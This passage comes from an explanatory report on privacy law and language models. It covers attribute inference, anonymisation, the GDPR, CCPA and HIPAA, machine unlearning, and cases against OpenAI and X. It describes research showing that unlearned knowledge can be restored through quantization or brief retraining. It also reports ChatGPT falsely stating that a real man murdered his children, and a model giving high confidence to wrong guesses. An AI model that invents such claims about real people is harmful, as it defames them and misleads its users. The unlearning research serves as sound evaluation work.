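Other experiments found that some guesses are weak. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude inferred people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, the same as if it had always answered "White". Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers by people aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers to the right person when it could see the three ages, but without them it succeeded in estimating the teenager's age in only 26% of attempts. DeepSeek V4 matched only 23%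 of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, and reported 88% confidence on average. Lee chose texts that defy stereotypes, and three texts cannot show how common such errors are, but the results are a good reason to ignore a model's stated confidence.

Mental health conversations seem to reveal more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Synthetic conversations may contain clearer clues than real ones.

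Some models can also name the account that wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 names the username behind 69% of comments by very active Redditors. This ability depends on how much of the person's writing the model was trained on, whereas guessing a stranger's city does not.

### Rewriting text to prevent inference

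In the most promising defence, described in *GRASP* (2026), an adversary model guesses the writer's attributes from the text, and an editor model rewrites the text to remove the clues. The two steps repeat until the guesses fail or the edits have removed too much from the text.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several anonymization methods on two sets of Reddit-style texts in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. Their own method first works out what the writer is trying to say, then removes mainly the clues to personal details that aren't needed to say it. The usefulness score combines readability, faithfulness and similarity to the original, and is averaged here over both sets.

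| Method | Guesses right, set 1 | Guesses right, set 2 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65.0% | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Masking (Microsoft's tool) | 41.1% | 49.9% | 0.82 |
| Paraphrasing | 61.4% | 57.9% | 0.58 |
| Adversary and editor | 36.5% | 33.4% | 0.76 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 35.3% | 41.0% | 0.92 |

Paraphrasing does little to prevent these inferences because it changes many words but leaves the clues. Even after the best rewriting, an attacker was right about a third of the time. Some of those correct guesses were luck. Yan and colleagues note that altering text cannot stop guesses about attributes with few possible values, and random guessing gets sex right half the time. Shen and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on sex in the first set only from 89% to 73%.

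Yan and colleagues add a short string to the end of a post, and the string makes a model refuse to answer questions about the writer. On open models, this cut the accuracy of inferring personal attributes from around 50% to below 5%. But someone who wants to profile the writer could delete the string.

Larkfield could rewrite its forum posts before sharing them, which would protect members from whoever receives the corpus. But rewriting the posts would barely affect what the trained model can infer about other people, because the model would still learn about places, jobs and illnesses from the rest of its training data.

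### Inferences under the GDPR

An inference about an identifiable person is personal data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data because they express an opinion of his performance and may affect him. Darapaneni and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 opinion in which the EDPB's predecessor counted assessments as well as facts as personal data. A label such as "Probably a student, low income" on a forum account is the same kind of assessment.

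The Court has also extended Article 9's ban on using sensitive data to facts that have to be deduced. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to publish declarations of interests online, naming their spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce sexual orientation from it. In 2022, the Court held in C-184/20 that publishing the name was a use of sensitive data.

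A year later, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the Court applied the same reasoning to records of people's visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects. It added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

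Larkfield therefore needs an Article 9 exception, in practice explicit consent, to run a program that marks users as probably depressed. This is also profiling, which Article 4(4) defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's health, finances or behaviour. People can object to profiling that rests on legitimate interest, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must always stop. Article 22 adds a general ban, with exceptions, on purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

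### Inferences under the CCPA and HIPAA

The CCPA treats inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences, behaviour or similar traits. A chatbot company that records a user as "likely Catholic, probably unemployed" creates such a profile, but a shop that works out a customer's full ZIP code only to deliver a parcel does not.

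In a March 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that a business must disclose such inferences when a consumer asks what it holds about her, even if it generated them internally. The business may protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but it cannot withhold the inferences merely by asserting that they are trade secrets too. He also concluded that a business must disclose inferences drawn from public information, although it need not disclose the public information itself. A blogger in Fresno can therefore ask to see a profile that a developer inferred from her public posts. The opinion does not bind courts, but they usually give such opinions weight.

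Whether HIPAA applies again depends on who holds the information. Suppose a woman asks a consumer chatbot about seizures, driving rules and the side effects of an anticonvulsant, and the company that makes it records that she probably has epilepsy. The record is not PHI, even if her neurologist has written the same diagnosis in her chart, because the company is neither a covered entity nor working for one. If her hospital predicted epilepsy from her notes, the prediction would be PHI.

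Washington State's My Health My Data Act closes this gap for the people it protects. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, and it expressly covers information derived through machine learning.

### Whether a corpus becomes sensitive because a model could deduce sensitive facts

A strict reading of the Lithuanian case would make data sensitive as soon as someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. Language models can make deductions that no human reader would have time for, so under that reading the amount of sensitive data grows as models improve. *Lindenapotheke* supports the strict reading, since the Court accepted a probable link to the customer's health.

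The objection is that Article 9 would then cover almost any long text, and its distinction between sensitive and other data would mean little. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the premise, which it calls "everything from everything", and blames it partly on grandiose claims by AI researchers. The experiments give both sides some support, since Claude learned almost nothing about race from short posts, while long histories revealed a good deal.

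The Court has not settled the matter. In the Meta case, it left the German court to determine whether the data could actually reveal sensitive facts. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users say that holding large amounts of data that could support sensitive inferences does not automatically trigger Article 9, as long as the company does not draw those inferences and takes measures to prevent them. The guidelines predate the Lithuanian ruling.

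The most workable reading is that sensitivity depends on what the passage itself reveals. A message that asks about doses of an anticonvulsant reveals an illness to any informed reader, so Larkfield should treat it as sensitive even if the word "epilepsy" never appears. A filter that searches for the names of illnesses is therefore not enough. A collection of recipes might statistically hint at the writer's religion, but it seems reasonable to treat it as sensitive only once somebody uses it to infer that religion.

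### Whether the law regulates the ability or the act

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, so its rules on inferences apply when someone uses a model to infer, for example, a woman's age from her text. The model's ability to do so does not trigger them. California's AB 1008 comes closer to regulating ability, because it recognises that personal information can exist in AI systems that are able to output it, but it does not ban any ability.

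Rules that apply only after someone has been profiled will rarely help, because most people never learn that it happened. There is a good case for going further. There are also far fewer developers to supervise than users. In Staab and colleagues' tests, no provider's models refused more than 10.7% of the requests, and many of those refusals seemed to be triggered by upsetting subjects such as domestic violence.

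The argument against banning models that can infer personal attributes is that inference about people is a large part of what makes data useful. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) discusses a strict rule under which nobody may learn more about a person from a published result. The rule would forbid a study showing that smoking causes cancer, because readers would learn something about every smoker, including those who took no part. A ban on these models would have the same flaw, since their ability to infer attributes comes from general knowledge and reasoning.

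Regulating specific products would be more practical than banning the underlying models. For example, a lawmaker could forbid a service that scores strangers' mental health from their posts. Models' ability to infer such attributes already matters indirectly, because a controller that claims its data are anonymous must consider what a recipient with a good model could infer from them.

### The developer, the deployer or the person asking

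Under the GDPR the controller is responsible, and the same guess can have different controllers:

- A recruiter pastes an applicant's blog into a business account and asks whether she is pregnant. The employer is the controller, and Larkfield is normally its processor.
- A man asks about his neighbour out of curiosity. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it probably does not apply to him, but Larkfield cannot use his exemption.
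- Larkfield guesses its own users' incomes to choose advertisements. Larkfield is the controller.

The developer of a model that Larkfield only adapted does not decide whose text goes in or why, so it would normally have no duties for any of these guesses. But it may be the only party able to train the model to refuse them, which is the main argument for making developers share responsibility. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated scores on which lenders relied heavily. A company that sells guesses about named people should expect the same treatment. The comparison is weaker for a company that supplies a general-purpose model, since it does not know whom its customers will ask about.

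Developers can also object that a model cannot easily tell bad requests from good ones. The operator of a site for adults may want to identify children's accounts, and a doctor may want a second opinion on what a patient's letter suggests. A refusal rule broad enough to stop the recruiter would probably also stop the operator and the doctor.

### False inferences and how to correct them

A false inference is still personal data, since *Nowak* covers opinions and the Meta ruling applies whether or not the information is correct. A company might cite an older case, *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014). The Court held there that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, partly because the applicant could not check it for accuracy. By that reasoning, a model's chain of reasoning might not be personal data either, but the case is a poor defence for the conclusion "probably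 ill", because that conclusion is about the person.

Correction is harder. Article 16 of the GDPR lets a woman have a record corrected if it wrongly states that she has epilepsy. But if the record states that a model estimated a 25% chance of epilepsy, the company can reply that the record is true because the model did make that estimate. The EDPB's predecessor accepted much of this argument in its guidelines on profiling. In its example, a medical practice's computer puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The label is not necessarily inaccurate if he never becomes ill, but he may add his own statement.

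*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which argues from Indian constitutional law, describes a related problem in which a job applicant accepts that her employment history is recorded correctly but rejects the conclusion that it shows poor integrity. Correcting the history would not help her, because she disputes what the institution infers from it.

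A sensible test is how the company uses the guess. If Larkfield treats everyone above 25% as ill, it has in practice recorded them as ill, and they should be able to correct that record.

### The 49,000

Suppose Larkfield runs a program on the writing of 1 million people to find those with a certain mental illness, which 2% of them have, and sells the list to advertisers. The program detects 80% of those who are ill and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

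- Of the 20,000 people who are ill, it flags 16,000 and misses 4,000.
- Of the 980,000 who are not, it flags 49,000.

The list has 65,000 names, and about three in four are wrong. Larkfield could still advertise that its program classifies 94.7% of people correctly, though a program that flagged nobody would score 98%. Real systems could easily do as badly. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), the best model had a recall of 77% and a precision of 73%. To keep that precision in a population where only 2% are ill, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of the people who are not ill.

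What the 49,000 can do depends on where they live. The table assumes that Larkfield had no explicit consent.

| A wrongly flagged person wants to | GDPR | CCPA | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the flag | Yes | Yes, as an inference in a profile | No |
| Correct it | Yes, or add a statement | She can ask, and add a statement if Larkfield refuses | No |
| Have it deleted | Yes, because the use is unlawful | Unclear | No |
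| Stop the sale | Yes | Yes, by opting out | No |
| Sue for compensation | Yes, if she can prove damage | No | No |

It is unclear whether the CCPA's right to deletion covers the flag, because that right applies to information that a business collected "from" the consumer, and Larkfield produced the flag itself. She could also use her right to limit the use of sensitive information.

HIPAA gives people no rights here because Larkfield is not acting for a hospital. If a hospital had flagged its own patients, they could see the flag in the records the hospital uses to make decisions about them and ask for an amendment. If the hospital refused, they could add a statement of disagreement.

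Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and one man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a particular party. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Court held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show damage, but it did not have to be serious.

All these rights depend on people asking. If 1% of the 49,000 find out and complain, Larkfield corrects 490 records and sells the other 48,510. The 4,000 people it missed have no reason to complain about the list unless a clinic uses it to decide whom to offer help.

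### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, legal and ethics scholars at Oxford, proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law gives people a fair amount of control over the data that go into an analysis and much less over the conclusions that come out. Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

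- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could later challenge an inference as unreasonable, even if nobody could prove it false. Having to explain how reliable its list is would probably stop Larkfield's project, because the company would have to disclose that three in four flags are wrong. This would protect the 48,510 people who never complained.

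*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) calls reasonableness a potentially subjective test and argues that businesses should be free to draw even unreasonable inferences, as long as they do not infringe people's rights or break consumer law. It proposes instead a right to negotiate with a human being, who would have to explain enough to make the negotiation meaningful. The objection that the test is subjective is only partly persuasive, because courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness and error rates can be measured. It is stronger when applied to which data are an acceptable basis for an inference, because people disagree about that for moral reasons that statistics cannot settle.

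The GDPR now gives people some protection against inferred data, and perhaps always did, although Zaman and Garimella cite Wachter and Mittelstadt's 2019 article for the view that it gives virtually none. The Lithuanian, Meta and *SCHUFA* rulings came after that article, and in 2025 the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a person refused a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. But companies owe that explanation only to people who ask for it, and only for automated decisions with serious effects. A general duty to justify inferences in advance would need new legislation, and legislators would have to decide whether an advertiser's mailing list is important enough to be covered.

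## Removing one person's data, or a whole model

Suppose the Californian woman with epilepsy used Larkfield's chatbot during a long stay in Berlin, so both the GDPR and the CCPA cover her conversations. Larkfield fine-tuned its model on them, relying on legitimate interest. After returning home, she asks the company to delete everything it has about her.

### Five copies of one conversation

Her words may now exist in five places, and the law treats each a little differently.

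| Copy | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Access, correction, erasure and objection | Access, correction and deletion |
| Raw training export | The same, unless Larkfield cannot tell which text is hers | The same, though Larkfield may claim an exception for internal uses she would expect |
| Filtered training set | The same, unless the text is anonymous | No duties if the text is deidentified |
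| Model weights | The same, if the model retains her data | The same, if the system can output her data |
| Answers about her | Each answer must meet the accuracy rule | Unclear, if the model made the statement up |

Addae and colleagues point out that user data can also end up in caches and in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

Larkfield can use her account number to find all her messages in the live database. The GDPR normally gives Larkfield a month to respond, plus two more for complex requests, and the CCPA gives it 45 days, which it can extend once. Under both laws, Larkfield must pass the request on to its contractors and to most companies that received her data. California's regulations let a business wait to delete data from backups until it next restores or uses them. The GDPR has no such rule, so Larkfield should overwrite its backups on a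 short, fixed cycle.

Larkfield should also treat her request as an objection to training. Otherwise, it could delete her chat history and still use the exported copy in its next training run. It should search the export before emptying the database, because if the export has no account numbers, her original messages are the best way to find the copies.

If nothing links the export to her, Article 11 of the GDPR excuses Larkfield from most of these duties until she supplies information that identifies her text. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a dispute of this kind. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and later complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person. It said it could search for a verified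 identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every mention of them. Its search did not find the address. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The complainant was dissatisfied with OpenAI's first reply but did not answer the authority's question about the second reply. The authority therefore closed the file in May 2025, almost two years after the original request, without deciding whether searching for one email address is enough. Such a search does very little for people whom others mention by name.

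Larkfield has replaced names and removed duplicates in the filtered set, but it can still find her text if it keeps a fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) for each conversation. California's regulations count deidentifying information as deleting it, while the GDPR would accept only full anonymisation in place of deletion.

Removing a person's data from a model's weights is harder than deleting it from a dataset. The GDPR's right to erasure (Article 17) has no exception for data that is technically difficult to remove. KC and colleagues find it unclear how anyone could fully exercise their rights over data in the weights.

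HIPAA would give her weaker rights if her neurologist worked at the hospital whose notes Larkfield summarises. She could not have the notes deleted, but she could normally get a copy within 30 days and ask for an amendment, which the hospital may refuse if the note is accurate and complete. She could also ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years. The list would include a disclosure to researchers under a waiver, but not the hospital's use of her notes for its own operations or the release of de-identified notes.

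### When a court forbids deletion

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered chats that consumers had deleted, but not enterprise customers' chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 the district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations.

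The CCPA lets a business keep data it needs to comply with a legal obligation, including a court order to preserve it. The GDPR's matching exception covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an order from a New York court does not qualify. A company can instead rely on the exception for data that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, but it is hard to argue that a copyright case about news articles requires every deleted chat in Europe.

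If Larkfield received such an order, it should move the woman's conversations to a separate store that its training team cannot open, and tell her what it is keeping and why. The order would not allow it to train on them.

### Retraining

Retraining without her text is the only method certain to remove its influence. This could cost many millions of dollars for a general-purpose model, but Larkfield only fine-tuned a model that had not been trained on Larkfield's conversations, so it can go back to the saved original and repeat the fine-tuning without her conversations.

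Suppose one fine-tuning run costs $40,000 and Larkfield receives 300 deletion requests a quarter. Retraining after each request would cost $12 million a quarter, while a single run each quarter for the whole batch would cost about $133 per request. Nobody would wait longer than three months, the longest period the GDPR allows for answering a complex request. An authority might still object that routine batching doesn't justify extending the deadline to three months.

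Developers can also plan for deletion by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts (shards), training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. One request then requires retraining only one model, or 5% of the work. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, note that such methods can still require a lot of computing when there is a lot to remove. For Larkfield, sharding would be worse than handling the requests in a single batch. Its 300 requests would almost certainly affect all 20 shards, and handling them one by one would take as much computing as 15 complete runs. Each model would also learn from only a twentieth of the conversations.

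### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so each step makes that text less probable. This alone soon damages the model's other abilities, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep.

Boutet and Magnana tested a different method on small models. They randomly reset half of the neurons in the last layer, then retrained the model on the same data without training it to predict blacklisted words. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 928 hospital discharge summaries for 64 passes, then ran 13 more passes for unlearning, about 20% of the original number. BERT, which fills in missing words, almost stopped predicting identifying terms, and its accuracy on missing words recovered to the earlier 72%. GPT-2, which generates text, lost more accuracy.

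They also made an ordinary pre-trained BERT forget 380 names and other terms from a collection of books. The model predicted such terms 470,000 times before unlearning, 60,000 times after one pass and 30,000 after two. But it predicted the rarest terms slightly more often than before. That matters for requests to remove one person's data, because a person's surname is much more likely to be a rare term than a common one. The method also needs the original training text, so a hospital could not use it after deleting the notes.

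Boutet and Magnana did not try to recover what they had removed. Researchers who have tried usually succeed to a large extent:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), compressed unlearned models by storing each weight with only four bits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Models treated with methods that protect general quality had kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. After compression they had 83% of it. These methods change the weights so little that rounding often restores the old values.
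- Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), undid the best unlearning methods they tested with at most 16 steps of further training. They were studying dangerous knowledge, not personal data.
- Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts, which the retraining had not mentioned and which nobody could work out from the ones it had.

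*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for removing text from a trained model, using news articles and books. Only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been removed. Most left the model assigning the removed text an unusually high or suspiciously low probability, and an attacker can infer from either that the text was once in the training data. The methods often made the model worse in general, and they handled repeated requests badly, which matters because deletion requests arrive one after another.

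These attacks mostly require the weights, so they threaten a published model much more than a chatbot on Larkfield's own servers. They also concern books, news and general facts, so it is less clear how well one person's conversation survives unlearning. Still, these results give Larkfield no basis for promising her that it is gone.

### Whether blocking an answer counts as erasure

| Method | Removes her text's influence? | Main cost |
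|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Yes | Computing, unless Larkfield can restart from a clean model |
| Retraining the affected shard | Yes | Weaker models, and little saving when there are many requests |
| Approximate unlearning | Partly, and often reversibly | Some quality, and no proof of removal |
| Blocking outputs | No | Blocks harmless answers too |

The cheapest option is a filter that stops the chatbot from answering questions about the person. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) lists output filters and later attempts to remove data from a model among the measures that can help a developer in the balancing test. If people report that a model has reproduced their data, the developer can use the reports to test unlearning techniques. But the board does not equate a filter with erasure.

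The best argument that blocking is enough is an analogy to search engines. When someone wins a removal request against Google, Google removes a link but the page stays online. The GDPR does not define erasure, and if nobody could reasonably extract a person's data from the model, the model would no longer contain personal data about them. A regulator could accept blocking on this basis for a model that Larkfield keeps on its own servers.

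The comparison is imperfect because the page Google leaves online belongs to someone else, while the weights are Larkfield's own copy, and anyone who holds them can bypass the filter. The better view is that blocking satisfies the right to erasure only if Larkfield can also show, with extraction tests on the unfiltered model, that her data cannot realistically be recovered. In California, where the legal test is whether a system can output the information, a filter is more likely to be enough.

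Filters are also imprecise. One that blocks "Mia Müller" stops the chatbot from discussing anyone with that name, but does nothing when a user describes the person without naming her. In late 2024 ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, and OpenAI said a tool had flagged it by mistake. A filter also needs a list of names, so Larkfield would have to keep the name of someone who asked it to delete everything.

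### False statements about real people

noyb has tested the GDPR's accuracy rule in two complaints against OpenAI. Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay.

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was not possible. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried to settle the case, then decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority over it. The Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaints unit in January 2025, and it was still pending at the end of 2025.

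The other complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence, according to Fortune (2025). None of this had happened. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. This case also went to Ireland. The log's last entry dates from June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026.

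The usual remedies work poorly in such cases. ChatGPT probably generated a plausible story around Holmen's unfamiliar name, since there was no false report for it to memorise. Deleting his data from the training set might make things worse, because the model would have fewer true facts to draw on. Training the model to decline to answer when it lacks information, or letting it look people up in reliable sources, would help.

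In May 2024, a task force of the European authorities wrote that people are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about individuals as accurate, and that warnings about mistakes are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy rule. The task force thus largely rejected the argument that chatbot answers are predictions, not records, and that a warning tells users so, though its report did not decide any case. The argument has some force about what counts as a "reasonable step", because no developer can check every possible sentence about every person. It has much less force after someone has reported a specific falsehood.

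Canada moved faster than the EU. PPC Land (2026) reports that four Canadian privacy regulators jointly found in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial law in developing and launching ChatGPT, and that accuracy was one of the seven issues in their report.

### The EDPB's three scenarios

If the whole training run was unlawful, for example because the developer had no legal basis, the EDPB's 2024 opinion says that authorities can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. They must consider whether a milder measure such as retraining would be enough, and weigh the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible.

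This answered a question that lawyers had disagreed about. When X stopped using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot in 2024, the law firm RPC's *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* said that a company might have to delete the training data but would not have to delete the resulting model.

The opinion then considers what happens to later uses of the model:

| Who uses the model | Does it retain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
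|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Depends on the case, and counts against the developer in a new balancing test |
| Another company | Yes | That company must justify its own use and have checked how the model was trained |
| Either | No | None on the use of the model, though authorities can still punish the training |

Suppose Larkfield built its chatbot by fine-tuning a start-up's base model. If the base model retains personal data, Larkfield's check on how the start-up trained it should also cover whether any of the data came from a data breach. The check has to be more thorough for riskier uses, so a chatbot that sorts job applicants needs a more thorough check than one that suggests recipes.

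The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account, but the declaration doesn't settle the matter. Safeguards that the start-up built in and Larkfield cannot switch off would help Larkfield. A published ruling against the start-up would hurt Larkfield badly, since it could not claim ignorance. If an authority ordered the start-up to erase data, the start-up might also have to notify Larkfield.

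The anonymous-model scenario seems generous to developers, although they have to prove the model is anonymous and authorities can still order corrective measures against them. A developer with enough money could treat the fine as a cost of training.

### American orders to delete models

The FTC began ordering companies to delete models before European authorities did. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement included no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

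| Company | Year | Source of the data | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Users' photos | None |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Children using a diet app | $1.5 million |
| Ring | 2023 | Customers' home videos | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Photos of shoppers | None |

All four settlements required the company to delete models or algorithms as well as data. Deletion is an important remedy because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. None of the four cases involved a language model, but the same reasoning readily applies to one. If Larkfield had trained on its 2020 logs after promising to use them only to answer users, the FTC could demand that it delete the fine-tuned model.

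An order to delete a model, like Everalbum's, is simple when a company built a small model from its own data. With a general-purpose model, unlawful text might be a tiny part of the training set, and deleting the whole model would look disproportionate. The EDPB's opinion allows regulators to order retraining instead, and an FTC settlement could require that too.

### The Italian fine on OpenAI

The largest attempt in Europe to punish a chatbot developer failed over jurisdiction. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a decision of Italy's data protection authority, followed an investigation that began after a bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal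 basis, and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to report the breach, and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

The fine drew criticism for its size. OpenAI said the fine was almost 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) compared it with Clearview AI's €20 million fine for mass face recognition, but thought the findings were hard to contest.

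In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when the investigation began, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment, and the court held that any case without a final decision by that point had to move to Ireland, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

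The Italian authority had argued that violations completed before the move remained under its jurisdiction. The court replied that a judge would then have to examine the merits to determine who could investigate. That procedural point is sound, but the ruling lets a company choose its regulator during an investigation. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful or consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal.

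### Ireland, X and Grok

The Irish authority has relied more on pressure than on decisions. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X suspended the practice, and the case closed after X agreed to make the suspension permanent, according to Smalley's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The agreement covered a particular set of posts and did not settle whether such training is lawful in general.

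In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts by users in the EU, including whether it was lawful and transparent. In February 2026 it opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images that Grok had apparently made of real people, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It does not appear to have decided either case by early December.

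On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on users' private messages (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). Their AI agents could read these messages after users connected an email or messaging account. The companies committed not to use them for training, and no fine was needed. The Commission called such training incompatible with the GDPR, partly because the people at the other end of the messages are unlikely to know about the agent. No messages had reached a model, so nobody had to work out how to remove them. The statement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep this commitment.

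### What breaking the rules costs

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, which has annual revenue of $80 million, the limit is €20 million, about a quarter of that revenue. California can fine up to $2,663 for each violation and $7,988 for each intentional one, so ignoring 1,000 deletion requests could cost Larkfield up to $2.7 million, or up to $8 million if the violations were intentional.

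Fines are much rarer than these limits suggest. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and noyb says that Ireland has collected just 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies, according to PPC Land. If Larkfield faced a 1.3% chance of a €1 million fine for ignoring deletion requests, the expected cost would be €13,000, compared with $160,000 a year for retraining every quarter. The 1.3% includes many trivial complaints, so a company that openly ignored requests would face a higher risk, but that risk would have to be roughly ten times as high before the fine alone made compliance cheaper.

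An order to delete the model changes that calculation. If the chatbot brings in half of Larkfield's revenue and is offline for 30 days, the company loses about $3.3 million in sales, even if rebuilding the model costs only $40,000. No EU or US privacy authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model so far. Larkfield can limit the damage from such an order by keeping a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and a record of which conversations went into each later version.
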